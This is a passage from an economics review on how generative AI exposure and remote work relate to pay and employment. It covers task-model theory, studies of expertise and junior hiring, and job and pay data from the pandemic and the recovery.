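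That result is compatible with the 0.77 correlation because Frey and Osborne's estimates are high for routine work, including much manual work that people cannot do at home. The close overlap between remote work and exposure to technology is therefore specific to generative AI, and a table made in 2013 would have shown little overlap.

### Whether AI complements remote jobs

Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), economists at the International Monetary Fund, built a complementarity score in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* to separate jobs where AI would replace the worker from jobs where it would assist one who stays in charge. They reasoned that people would be slow to leave AI unsupervised in some settings, such as a courtroom or an operating theatre, however capable it became. The score, called theta, averages six features of an occupation, which they took from O*NET:

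- communication, such as face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
- physical conditions, such as working outdoors or close to other people
- how serious, frequent and independent the worker's decisions are
- how unstructured the work is and how little of it is already automated
- how much preparation the job requires

Judges and surgeons score high, and telemarketers score low. A high score means that a human is likely to remain in charge. It does not show that AI has made anyone in the occupation more productive. The economists chose the features using their own judgement.

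In *Remote Work and AI*, a preliminary draft, Gallacher (2024) tested whether remote jobs are the kind that AI complements. He compared 646 American occupations using Dingel and Neiman's classification, Felten, Raj and Seamans's AI exposure index and theta. He used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changes the odds that an occupation is teleworkable. A positive coefficient means higher odds.

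| Characteristics included | Coefficient on AI exposure | Coefficient on theta |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | 2.11 | |
| Theta | | 0.64 (not statistically significant) |
| Both | 2.16 | −3.82 |
| Both, and annual pay | 2.05 | −6.21 |
| Both, and hourly pay | 1.98 | −8.32 |

Teleworkability is strongly linked to AI exposure. By the first row's estimates, an occupation with an exposure score of 0, around the middle of the index, has a 24% chance of being teleworkable, compared with 73% for an occupation with a score of 1.

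Complementarity matters only when exposure is held equal. For occupations with an AI exposure score of 1, the third row's estimates imply a 79% chance of being teleworkable at a theta of 0.5 and a 72% chance at 0.6. The difference widens when pay is taken into account. Gallacher suggests customer service as a remote job that AI may replace, and surgery as an on-site job where AI could assist with diagnosis and planning.

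Some of this result probably comes from how the measures are built. Theta is higher for occupations that involve working outdoors, while Dingel and Neiman rule out remote work for occupations that involve doing so every day. Theta is also higher for occupations with more face-to-face discussion and closeness to other people, which tend to go with the public-facing work that their classification excludes. The two measures would therefore tend to diverge even if AI helped remote and on-site workers equally. A fairer test would recalculate theta without its physical and face-to-face components.

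The pattern is also less clear in broader comparisons. Across 22 major occupational groups, the coefficient on theta was negative at equal AI exposure but not statistically significant, possibly because there were so few groups. Across industries and across cities, it was positive when Gallacher accounted only for AI exposure, but disappeared when he also accounted for pay. The evidence that remote jobs are less complementary to AI therefore comes mostly from one comparison of detailed occupations in an unfinished paper.

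### Japanese evidence on telework and automation

Baldwin and Okubo reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that telework and automation are complements. They used seven waves of a survey of about 10,000 Japanese workers, which ran from just before COVID-19 reached Japan into 2022. Respondents reported which software they used, including telework tools such as Zoom and Slack and tools that automate office tasks.

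In 2020, occupations that used a lot of telework software also used a lot of software that automates repetitive tasks. Computer engineers and researchers were the heaviest users, while people who worked on their feet used little of either. Between 2020 and 2022, use of both kinds of software tended to grow in the same occupations. Software for managing staff was an exception, with weak signs that firms needed less of it as fewer people came to the office.

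The fifth wave asked workers whether they expected AI and robots to assist or replace their work. In occupations where people expected more telework, they also expected more automation. But the survey reached only people with jobs. If automation let a firm do the same work with half its staff, the remaining half might report using more of both technologies, and the survey would miss the people who had left. Baldwin and Okubo call their evidence weak and preliminary.

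Gallacher says that his finding is the opposite of Baldwin and Okubo's but that the studies are not directly comparable. Their Japanese data come from the pandemic and almost entirely predate ChatGPT, so the automation covered is mostly older, rule-based software. The studies also use the word "complement" differently. Baldwin and Okubo asked whether employers adopt telework and automation together, while Gallacher asked whether AI is likely to assist people in remote jobs or replace them.

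Both findings could be true of the same workplace. A call centre might have its staff work from home and install a chatbot in the same year, which would make the technologies complements in Baldwin and Okubo's sense. If the chatbot then took over most of the calls, it would also be a substitute for the staff.

### Pay in the four groups

The three example occupations exposed to both shocks all pay well above the national median of about $51,000, which is not what we would expect if exposure fell mainly on low-paid workers. Knowledge and professional service workers are not insulated from either shock.

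Workers exposed to AI but not to remote work complicate any simple reversal of the claim. Apart from engineers, the examples are clerical workers earning around the national median or less. Software developers and tellers are both highly exposed to AI, but developers earn about three times as much, so the average pay of "AI-exposed workers" describes neither group well. Clerical workers also lack the option of working from home, which protected many professionals when workplaces closed in 2020.

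In these examples, the ability to work from home is more closely related to pay than AI exposure is. All seven occupations that people can largely do from home pay more than the national median, while six of the seven on-site occupations pay less. Therapists are the lowest paid of the remote group, at about $64,000, and electricians are the highest paid of the on-site group, at about $62,000. The table includes only selected occupations, and adding mechanical engineers would break the pattern.

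Pay also varies widely among occupations with low exposure to both shocks. Janitors earn about $37,000, but electrical power-line installers, who are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, earned about $93,000 in May 2024, more than accountants. Construction and extraction jobs paid an average of $65,360 in May 2025, only 6% below the average for all American jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Manual work is therefore not always badly paid, nor is it always the first to suffer from new technology.

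Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women's occupations are more exposed to AI than men's at every age. Within the most exposed fifth, men are more concentrated in technical jobs such as software development, which people can do from home and which pay far more than clerical work.

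## Theory: how exposure raises or lowers pay

Software developers and bank tellers are both highly exposed to AI, yet AI could raise pay in one occupation and cut it in the other. One explanation comes from the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed since 2018. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out its current form.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

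In the task model, the economy produces output by completing many tasks, and each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. The pay of a group of workers depends on how much the economy produces and on how many of the tasks the group does. A task is automated when a machine or program can do it more cheaply than the people who were doing it.

Automation has two opposing effects on pay. The displacement effect lowers the pay of the workers automation displaces, because they have to crowd into the tasks that remain. The productivity effect raises pay, because automation makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and demand for every other task rises.

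Technology can also create new tasks, which raises pay for the people who do them. Radiology, for example, became a large occupation only after imaging technology improved. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by David Autor and colleagues, reports that new work pays a premium because few people have the expertise it requires.

In the simplest version of the model, where no group can take over another group's tasks, the three effects add up to

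percentage change in pay = (1 ÷ σ) × (Y − D + N)

- Y is the productivity effect, the percentage rise in the economy's output. If new tasks appear, the growth in the total number of tasks comes off this figure.
- D is the percentage of the group's tasks that machines take over.
- N is the group's new tasks, as a percentage of the tasks it already had.
- σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Acemoglu and colleagues assume it is below 1, which means that tasks are poor substitutes.

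The equation holds the number of workers in each group fixed, so any loss of work appears as lower pay. In practice, some of it would appear as lost jobs.

In an imaginary economy, analysts and tellers each receive half of all wages, and σ is 0.5. AI automates 5% of the tasks in each occupation. Only analysts gain new tasks, such as checking the AI's forecasts.

| | Analysts | Tellers |
|---|---|---|
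| Productivity effect (Y) | +4% | +4% |
| Tasks AI takes over (D) | −5% | −5% |
| New tasks (N) | +4% | 0 |
| Sum | +3% | −1% |
| Change in pay (sum ÷ 0.5) | +6% | −2% |

An exposure index that covers only today's tasks would give the two occupations the same score, yet analysts' pay rises and tellers' pay falls.

The productivity effect is 4% here because the example assumes that AI does the automated tasks for about a fifth less than the workers did, and that the new tasks are worth about 50% more than they cost. If AI were only slightly cheaper than the workers, the productivity effect would be 3.5% and tellers' pay would fall by 3%. If AI did the tasks for a quarter of the cost, the productivity effect would be 6% and tellers' pay would rise by 2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that barely saves money "so-so" technology. It is the worst kind for the workers it displaces, because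 they lose tasks without the economy becoming much richer.

Average pay rises in all three versions of the example, as it always does in the model. This result depends on competitive markets, a ready supply of machines at a constant price, and unit production costs that do not change with scale. In the model, automation also lowers workers' share of national income in every case, even though it raises their average pay.

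Workers can usually compete for some of one another's tasks, which spreads the losses. Displaced tellers might apply for jobs as receptionists or shop assistants, which would limit the fall in tellers' pay but lower pay in those jobs. These ripple effects, as Acemoglu and colleagues call them, could hurt low-paid workers whose jobs AI cannot do. Earlier estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers.

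### When AI speeds up work without taking it over

Exposure scores also include tasks that AI speeds up while a person still does them. The task model does not imply that this kind of exposure raises pay.

Suppose AI makes the analysts in the imaginary economy 4% more productive at their existing tasks and takes none of them away. If σ is 0.5, analysts' pay does not change and tellers' pay rises by 4%. Analysts now produce more reports, but the economy has limited use for them without more of the work that tellers do. The price of a report falls enough to cancel out the analysts' productivity gain, and the tellers' work becomes more valuable. If tasks were easy to substitute, with a σ of 2, analysts' pay would rise by 3% and tellers' by 1%.

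The effect on pay therefore depends on how much more analysis customers would buy if it became cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that economists should stop calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", because new tasks reliably raise pay, while faster work on old tasks may not. The same caution applies to classifying chatbot conversations as automation or complementary use. An analyst who uses AI as an assistant all day could still end up with lower pay if every other analyst does the same.

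### Easy tasks and expert tasks

In the task model, automation's effect on a group's pay depends mainly on how many tasks the group loses and how much money automating them saves. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the difficulty of those tasks also matters. Their main example is two kinds of clerk in the United States who lost their routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018.

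| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned about a third less. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, and the percentages match those in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026).

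Computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping. The clerks who remained spent more of their time solving problems, which requires training. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as checking prices against official support levels, and left them counting, weighing and stacking goods. More people could do that work, so employers hired more clerks and paid them less.

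Autor and Thompson assume that experts can do every easier task, but novices cannot do expert tasks. They also assume that an occupation's tasks come as a bundle, so each worker has to do all the ones that machines have not taken over. Professionals still file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. When software removes easy tasks, the people who can do the rest become more productive and their pay rises, but employers have no use for applicants who could do only the easy part. Removing the hardest tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers pay.

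AI could raise or lower a financial analyst's pay. If AI gathers the data and draws the charts, the analyst has more time for judging investments, and the bank pays more for people who are good at it. If AI judges the investments well and leaves the analyst to look after clients, the bank can hire people with less training.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared each occupation's tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of jobs with those in O*NET in 2018 to see which had disappeared and which were new. To measure expertise, they scored the words in each task description. A rare word used mainly in one field, such as "elasticity" in economics, counts as a sign of expertise.

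Pay rose in occupations whose remaining tasks required more expertise, and employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of 0.1 standard deviations was associated with about 1.8% higher pay and 5% fewer workers. By contrast, occupations with 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more workers.

Researchers can compare changes in pay and employment to tell whether an occupation has only lost tasks or its expertise requirements have changed. If it only loses tasks, employers need less of its labour, so pay and employment should fall together. If its expertise requirements change, the number of people who can do the job changes, so pay and employment should move in opposite directions.

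The evidence is stronger for pay than for employment. When Autor and Thompson predicted changes in expertise from the routine tasks each occupation had in 1977, they found a clear effect on employment only after dropping four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. The theory assumes that every job includes some work machines cannot do, so these occupations do not fit it. Autor and Thompson had to leave bank tellers out of this test because the classification counted all of tellers' tasks as routine, leaving nothing to measure. The theory therefore offers little guidance about jobs that software could take over almost completely.

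Another possible reason the number of accounting clerks fell is that software made each clerk so productive that businesses needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's work grows more than proportionally as that work becomes cheaper, but they acknowledge that it is a plausible alternative.

Early evidence on AI gives the expertise argument some support. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found that, after ChatGPT's release, pay rose slightly faster in jobs where the exposed tasks were the lower-skilled ones.

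### Juniors and the work they learn from

Employers often give easy tasks to new recruits, so automating those tasks can raise experienced workers' pay while removing the usual way into the occupation. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices as learning by doing routine work alongside experts. In the model, automating that work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, because fewer novices learn what the experts know.

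Novices might be willing to pay for the training they are losing by accepting lower wages, especially since automation makes expertise more valuable. But wages cannot fall below zero, and young people find it hard to borrow against their future earnings, so some training that would benefit both novices and employers never happens.

Remote work could have a similar effect without automating anything. Lambert and Schindler built a model of a firm that hires juniors and seniors, and they represent the move to remote work as a change in two quantities:

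- φ (phi), the share of a senior's time that each junior takes up. Remote work raises it, because supervising and helping someone is harder at a distance.
- λ (lambda), the rate at which juniors learn enough to become seniors. Remote work lowers it, because juniors get less feedback and see less of how others work.

The firm compares what it can expect to gain from each kind of recruit:

value of a senior = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + share of seniors who leave each year)

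value of a junior = (yearly profit + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + share of juniors who leave each year + λ)

A firm's yearly profit from a junior is what the junior produces, minus the junior's pay and the cost of the senior's time. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, juniors' share of hires is the value of a junior divided by the combined value of a junior and a senior.

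Suppose a bank's senior analysts each produce $120,000 of work a year and earn $100,000, while its juniors each produce $60,000 and earn $40,000. Each junior takes up four hours of a senior's 40-hour week, so φ is 0.1. Supervising a junior therefore costs $12,000 a year, which leaves a profit of $8,000 on each one. The interest rate is 5%. Each year, 10% of seniors and 15% of juniors leave, and 25% of juniors become seniors, so λ is 0.25.

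| | Value of a junior | Value of a senior | Junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the office | $92,000 | $133,000 | 41% |
| Juniors need five hours of senior time a week | $85,000 | $133,000 | 39% |
| They also learn more slowly (λ = 0.20) | $79,000 | $133,000 | 37% |

Most of a junior's value to the bank comes from the prospect that they will become a senior, so a modest delay in training matters even though the junior's current work is just as good. The example leaves out that when juniors take up more senior time, that time becomes scarcer, which makes seniors more valuable and lowers the junior share a little more.

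In the model, slower learning reduces the junior share only if a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior. Extra supervision reduces that share only if a junior is worth more than the prospect of promotion alone, which is true when the junior's current work makes a profit. When Lambert and Schindler allow pay to adjust, higher supervision costs generally raise senior pay and lower junior pay, so some of the harm to juniors appears in wages instead of hiring.

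The two quantities are assumptions about remote work, and a firm could offset them with better management. AI could also change them. A chatbot that answered juniors' questions would free senior time and lower φ, making juniors more attractive to hire. If it did the juniors' work instead, it would lower the value of what they produce, and the firm would hire fewer of them. Lambert and Schindler's hiring data point to remote work more than AI as the cause of the recent decline in junior hiring.

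### Lower pay in exchange for working at home

People accept lower pay for jobs with pleasant features and demand higher pay for jobs with unpleasant ones. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Mas and Pallais (2017) that the average worker would give up about 8% of pay for the option to work from home.

An employer offering home working could in principle pay an analyst 8% less than the median salary of $102,740, or about $94,500, and still fill the job. The median analyst would then earn 2.6 times as much as the median cleaner instead of 2.8 times. Official figures would show a smaller pay gap, although the analyst would be no worse off and the cleaner would be no better off. Pay data alone can therefore make remote work look like a loss for professionals, even when they have accepted lower pay in exchange for it.

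The actual discount could be larger or smaller than 8%, because workers differ in how much they value working from home. When few jobs are remote, employers can fill them with the people who want them most and will accept a large pay cut. As remote jobs become common, employers also have to attract people who care less about working from home, and the discount should shrink.

Remote work may raise pay in on-site jobs whose workers could switch to remote ones. A bank that needs a receptionist at the front desk competes with companies that hire customer service staff to work from home, so it may have to pay more to keep its staff. Cleaners gain much less, because few of them can easily switch to a remote job.

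Juniors may be an exception. Many accept low pay partly because the job trains them, so a remote job that teaches them less should have to pay them more. That would work against the fall in junior pay in Lambert and Schindler's model and give firms another reason to hire experienced people.

### A larger pool of applicants

An employer that no longer needs people in the office can recruit much more widely. Some of the new applicants live too far to commute, and others could not have taken a job outside the home. Lambert and Schindler cite research linking home working to higher labour force participation.

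Within one country, remote work should lower pay in expensive cities, where employers used to be limited to local workers, and raise it in cheaper places, where skilled people used to have few employers to choose from. The occupation's national average pay could stay the same while some of its workers lost and others gained.

Employers can also recruit abroad. Acemoglu and colleagues show that offshoring tasks affects domestic pay in the same way as automating them. A phone company could have robots assemble its phones in the United States or have workers assemble them in Vietnam, and American assembly workers would lose the same tasks either way. In the pay equation, D includes the tasks that move abroad. As with automation, the savings raise output and pay elsewhere, and domestic workers fare worst when the savings are small. The comparison assumes that the country pays for the offshored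 work with exports. If those exports come from particular industries, demand for workers there also rises.

Automation and offshoring could be hard to tell apart, because both would lower pay and employment in occupations exposed to both AI and remote work, such as financial analysis.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table lists what should happen to different workers if each mechanism operated alone. Analysts represent high-paid workers, tellers and other clerks middle-paid ones, and cleaners low-paid ones. The last column covers juniors in exposed occupations.

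| Mechanism | High-paid | Middle-paid clerical | Low-paid on-site | Juniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks | Pay and jobs fall | Pay and jobs fall | No direct effect, but displaced clerks may compete for their jobs | Pay and jobs fall most if AI takes entry-level tasks |
| AI makes the economy more productive | Pay rises | Pay rises | Pay rises | Pay rises |
| AI creates new tasks | Pay and jobs rise if the tasks require their expertise | Pay and jobs rise only if clerks get the new tasks | Little effect | Depends on whether employers train them for the new tasks |
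| AI removes only easy tasks | Pay rises, jobs fall | Pay rises, jobs fall | No direct effect | Fewer openings |
| AI removes expert tasks | Pay falls, jobs rise | Pay falls, jobs rise | Some can move into better-paid work | More openings, at lower pay |
| Remote work makes training harder | Senior pay rises | Little effect on site | No direct effect | Fewer hires and lower pay |
| Workers accept less pay to work at home | Pay falls, but workers are no worse off on average | On-site pay rises relative to similar remote jobs | Little effect | Pay falls, unless they lose training |
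| Employers recruit remotely within the country | Pay falls in expensive cities and rises elsewhere | Little effect on site | Little effect | More competition from experienced applicants |
| Employers recruit abroad | Pay and jobs fall | Pay and jobs fall in clerical work that people can do remotely | No direct effect, but displaced workers may compete for their jobs | Pay and jobs fall most if entry-level tasks move first |

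These predictions describe pay and employment after everyone has adjusted. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models compare the economy before and after a change and skip the period in between, when displaced workers may be unemployed or have the wrong skills for the jobs available. Pay also changes slowly, so losses may first appear as fewer hires.

Several mechanisms can operate at once and partly cancel out. Stable pay for analysts could mean that AI has had no effect, or that new tasks have replaced the ones it took over. Examining pay and employment together helps distinguish a loss of tasks from a change in the expertise the work requires. It also helps to examine juniors and seniors separately, because an occupation's average pay can rise when it stops hiring beginners.

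The best way to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work is to look at people exposed to only one of them. If remote work is the main reason firms hire fewer juniors, junior hiring should hold up among mechanical engineers and receptionists, who are exposed to AI but mostly work on site, and fall among family therapists, who can work from home but have little AI exposure. If AI is the main reason, the pattern should be the reverse.

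## Job and pay records from the pandemic and the recovery

The strongest support for the claim that high-paid workers are insulated comes from the spring of 2020. American private employers were paying about 21% fewer people in late April than in mid-February, and the lowest-paid workers lost jobs at almost four times the rate of the highest-paid. But by 2021 pay was rising fastest for the lowest-paid, and researchers disagree about how much professionals gained from continuing to work at home.

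### Job losses by pay level

Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2020), in *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for about 26 million American workers, around a fifth of private employment. They sorted workers into fifths by their hourly pay in early February 2020 and kept each worker in the same fifth afterwards.

| Hourly pay in February 2020 | Change in employment by late April | Change by late June |
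|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth (up to $13.50) | −37% | −20% |
| Highest-paid fifth (above $32.45) | −10% | −4% |

Low-paid workers leave their jobs more often even in normal times. Between February and March, before most closures, workers in the lowest-paid fifth were 6.1 percentage points more likely than those in the highest-paid fifth to have left their employer. By early April the difference was 21.5 points, so ordinary turnover explains only a small part of that gap.

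Two other American studies from 2020 had similar results. Chetty and colleagues combined private companies' payroll and card-spending records. They found that well-off households sharply cut spending on in-person services, and that low-wage workers in affluent neighbourhoods lost jobs as a result. Mongey, Pilossoph and Weinberg found that people who could not do their jobs from home had less education, lower incomes and smaller savings than other workers, and that their employment fell further.

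High-paid workers were more likely to have their pay cut than to lose their jobs. Employers rarely cut basic pay. Between March and June 2019, only 1.6% of workers who stayed with the same firm had a cut, compared with 6.2% in the same months of 2020. More than three-quarters of the 2020 cuts went to the highest-paid fifth of workers, 13.4% of whom had one. A pay cut is usually a smaller loss than a layoff, but a study that counted only jobs would miss these cuts.

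Some people who lost their jobs in 2020 did not lose income. In late March, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits through the end of July. A full-time worker on $13.50 an hour earned $540 a week, so the supplement alone exceeded the old wage of anyone in the lowest-paid fifth who received it. *COVID-19 and (gender) inequality in income*, a study of Austrian policy, cites research that found income inequality rose in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden, but not in Germany, between January and May 2020. By September, government support had reversed the increase.

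### Closed businesses and jobs tied to a place

Low-paid workers might have lost more jobs because they could not work from home, or because so many of them worked in restaurants, hotels and shops, which governments closed and customers avoided. Both explanations apply to some workers, such as waiters. But if closures caused most of the job losses, the ability to work from home might matter little in a recession that left restaurants open.

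Cajner and colleagues tested how much industry mattered by comparing low-paid and high-paid workers in the same industry and in firms of similar size. This narrowed the gap in job loss only from 21.5 to 19.1 points. Also adjusting for age narrowed it to 16.5 points, since young workers earn less and were more likely to lose their jobs.

Closures could still have had a large effect, because they can affect workers in the same industry differently. A hotel that closes may lay off its cleaners and keep its accountant, who can work from home. The comparison does not count the gap between them as an effect of industry, even though the closure caused it, because both work in the same industry. The result does rule out the simpler explanation that low-paid workers were merely concentrated in the industries hit hardest.

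The losses in particular industries show that being tied to a workplace was not enough to cost people their jobs.

| Industry | Change in paid employment, mid-February to late April 2020 | Change to late June |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | −45.4% | −26.8% |
| Retail | −28.9% | −17.5% |
| Education | −16.2% | −18.9% |
| Construction | −13.8% | −4.0% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | −12.1% | −8.3% |
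| Finance and insurance | −1.2% | −4.9% |

Construction workers cannot do their jobs from home, yet construction lost only a slightly larger share of its workforce than professional services did, and by late June it had recovered more. Most teachers worked from home, but employment in education was still falling in June. In finance, tellers had to come in to the branch while analysts did not, and the industry as a whole lost almost none of its workforce in the first two months. Job losses were heaviest in work that brought staff close to customers, in businesses that could do without those staff for a while.

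Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2020), in *Inequality in the impact of the coronavirus shock*, measured the ability to work from home more directly, by asking people what percentage of their tasks they could do at home. They surveyed at least 4,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in April 2020. More than 40% of American workers who could do none of their tasks at home had already lost their jobs, and the rate fell steadily as the percentage rose. The average percentage of tasks that workers in an industry could do at home accounted for 66% of the variation in job loss across industries in the United States, 44% in the United Kingdom and 24% in Germany.

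The percentage also predicted job loss among people in the same industry and occupation. In the United States and Britain, occupation and the ability to work from home together explained the whole difference in job loss between people with and without a degree. They did not explain why women lost more jobs than men.

This is better evidence than an industry average because it compares, for example, two administrators in the same kind of firm, only one of whom can work from home. But it relies on people's own judgement, and someone who has just lost a job may rate it as harder to do remotely than a colleague who kept theirs would. The sample also came from an online panel that overrepresented women and graduates, although reweighting it did not change the results.

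Only 5% of German workers had lost their jobs by early April, compared with 20% of Americans and 17% of Britons. Even among Germans who could do none of their work from home, fewer than 10% had. German cleaners and waiters could do about as little of their work from home as American ones, but far fewer of them lost their jobs. Germany has a long-established short-time work scheme, in which employers cut hours instead of staff and the government makes up part of the lost pay. The scheme covered 34% of employees. German law also makes it harder to dismiss workers.

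### Faster pay growth at the bottom

As businesses reopened in 2021, the United States had more job vacancies than unemployed people. Restaurants, warehouses and shops raised pay to attract staff, and many low-paid workers, especially young people without degrees, moved to better-paying employers. Workers in the occupations that had lost the most jobs in 2020 got the largest raises. Autor, Dube and McGrew estimated in 2023 that this wage growth had undone roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the pay gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

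Average pay had already risen by about 6% between February and April 2020, because so many low-paid people dropped out of the average. Cajner and colleagues followed the same workers from one pay period to the next and found almost no increase. The later gains were actual raises, and they came more from a shortage of workers than from anything about the jobs themselves.

The faster growth has since ended. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta compares the pay of the same people a year apart, and by the second half of 2025 it found smaller raises for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter. The earlier gains are still part of low-paid workers' wages, but the pay gap widens again for as long as their raises stay smaller.

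Remote work may also have helped narrow the pay gap, because professionals may have accepted smaller raises in return for working at home. Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova (2025), in *Why Remote Work Stuck*, cite an estimate that this exchange took 2 percentage points off overall wage growth. Well-paid people do most of the remote work, so most of the reduction would have been in their raises.

### Pay among people who work from home

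Remote workers earn more than similar people who work on site. In *Remote Work, Wages, and Hours Worked in the United States*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics working paper, Pabilonia and Vernon (2024) compared full-time employees who usually worked from home with those who travelled to work. They used the Census Bureau's large annual American Community Survey and adjusted for age, education, family, industry, broad occupation and region. Remote workers earned 7.8% more per hour in 2019 and 13.3% more in 2021, while their share of the workforce rose from 4.1% to 19.9%.

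In 2021, the pay premium for remote work was 20.8% in sales and 16.8% in management, but remote workers in healthcare support earned 5.5% less than their on-site colleagues. Among white-collar workers, the premium was above 10% at every level of pay and had grown most since 2019 for those on lower pay. Blue-collar remote workers used to earn less than those on site, but by 2021 they earned 3.6% more.

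Remote workers probably earn this premium mainly because they have better-paid jobs within each broad occupational group. Pabilonia and Vernon found that remote workers earned only 2% more than on-site workers in the same detailed occupation in 2019. Over the next two years, remote workers' real pay grew by 1.9%, compared with 0.5% for on-site workers, a difference that could be due to chance. Those figures imply a premium within detailed occupations of about 3.4% in 2021, a quarter of the headline figure. This estimate is rough because it uses occupational averages.

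Pabilonia and Vernon also calculated how much of the premium would remain if unmeasured differences between the two groups, such as ability, mattered as much as the measured ones and pushed in the same direction. The premium disappeared for men as a whole in most years but not for women, and at least 5% remained for white-collar workers in 2021. But Pabilonia and Vernon cite research on the call centres of a large American firm, where less productive workers chose remote jobs before the pandemic. If that were common, the true premium would be larger than the measured one.

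The sample includes only people who had worked full-time for at least 48 weeks of the 12 months before the survey. It therefore mostly shows how remote workers fared compared with on-site workers who had kept their jobs. For example, a cleaner laid off for three of those months is excluded and so does not lower the on-site average.

Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova estimate that American employees aged 25 to 64 did 15.9% of their work remotely in 2024, up from 6.8% in 2019. In the 2024 data, the pay premium was highest for people who worked from home about three days a week and lower for those who were fully remote or fully on site. They report that before the pandemic employers paid more for jobs that people could do remotely, whether or not they did, and that afterwards the premium shifted to people who actually worked from home.

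The apparent shift from potential to practice could come partly from better data. The main survey did not ask about telework before 2022, so Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova predicted each worker's remote hours in 2019 from occupation, industry, personal characteristics and an index of how suitable the occupation was for remote work. These predictions cannot distinguish between two similar analysts if only one of them worked at home.

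The paper also uses a model of hiring and bargaining to explain why remote work persisted. It attributes about 60% of the increase to workers valuing remote work more, 30% to better technology, and the rest to changes in the workforce. By that estimate, much of what professionals gained does not appear in their pay.

### Moving into a remote job

The most optimistic result for low-paid workers comes from Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility*. They followed American job changes between 2020 and 2024, using career histories posted on sites such as LinkedIn. They counted a new job as remote-eligible if at least half of the employer's recent advertisements for the same occupation in the same area offered remote or hybrid work. They weighted on-site hires to resemble remote-eligible ones in sex, ethnicity, previous pay, seniority, occupation, industry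 and employer.

People who moved into remote-eligible jobs had pay growth about 4.1% higher than similar people who moved into on-site jobs. The difference was 14.6% for the third of workers with the lowest previous pay, more than three times as large as for anyone else, and it was largest in the lowest tenth. People who moved into remote-eligible jobs were also about 2 percentage points more likely to move up in seniority. Zheng and Zhao argue that remote work lets people in places with few good jobs compete for jobs elsewhere.

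The gains shrink as the comparison becomes stricter:

| Comparison | Extra pay growth in remote-eligible jobs |
|---|---|
| Similar workers | 4.1% |
| Similar workers, allowing for pay trends in each occupation | 2.3% |
| The same person's remote-eligible and on-site moves | 2.1% |
| The same person's moves into the same occupation | 0.5% |

For someone who had been earning $50,000, that is a fall from about $2,000 a year to about $250. How much weight to give the last row depends on why people change occupation. If a remote job allowed a shop assistant to become a marketing coordinator, the better occupation is part of the benefit, and the last row wrongly leaves it out. If the shop assistant had just finished a marketing degree and would have made the move anyway, the first row wrongly counts the better occupation as an effect of remote work.

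The second possibility is serious for low-paid workers because Zheng and Zhao did not match workers on age or education. Many people with low previous pay are students or recent graduates leaving temporary jobs. Those who move into office work would get large raises and often remote-eligible jobs, while those who move from one shop to another would get neither. Zheng and Zhao give the stricter comparisons only for all workers together, so it is unclear how much of the 14.6% would remain under them.

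The salaries are also estimates, which the data company Revelio Labs predicts from occupation, seniority, employer and country, with a typical error of about 14%. Random errors largely cancel out over half a million remote-eligible moves, but two other problems remain. Two people with the same title at the same firm get the same predicted salary, even if one took a lower offer in order to work from home. The data therefore cannot show whether workers trade pay for flexibility, although Zheng and Zhao present their result as evidence against it. And because the prediction doesn't account for where in the country someone lives, it would overstate the raise of a worker in a cheap town whose new employer pays less there than at its headquarters. Zheng and Zhao found the largest gains among people from places with few technology jobs, where this error would be greatest.

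Few low-paid workers get the chance to move into remote-eligible jobs. These jobs made up about 2.3% of vacancies in this data, and the people who moved into them had typically earned around $66,000 before, compared with about $48,500 for those who moved into on-site jobs. Low-paid workers may each gain the most from the move, but most of the people who make it come from further up the pay scale, so the effect on the gap between high and low earners could go either way.

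### The pandemic as a guide to AI

The job losses of 2020 are a poor forecast of what AI will do. Work that consisted of files, messages and calls helped people keep their jobs in the pandemic, but language models can also do that kind of work. An analyst in a bank building, for example, was safer than the cleaner in 2020 but is more exposed to AI now.

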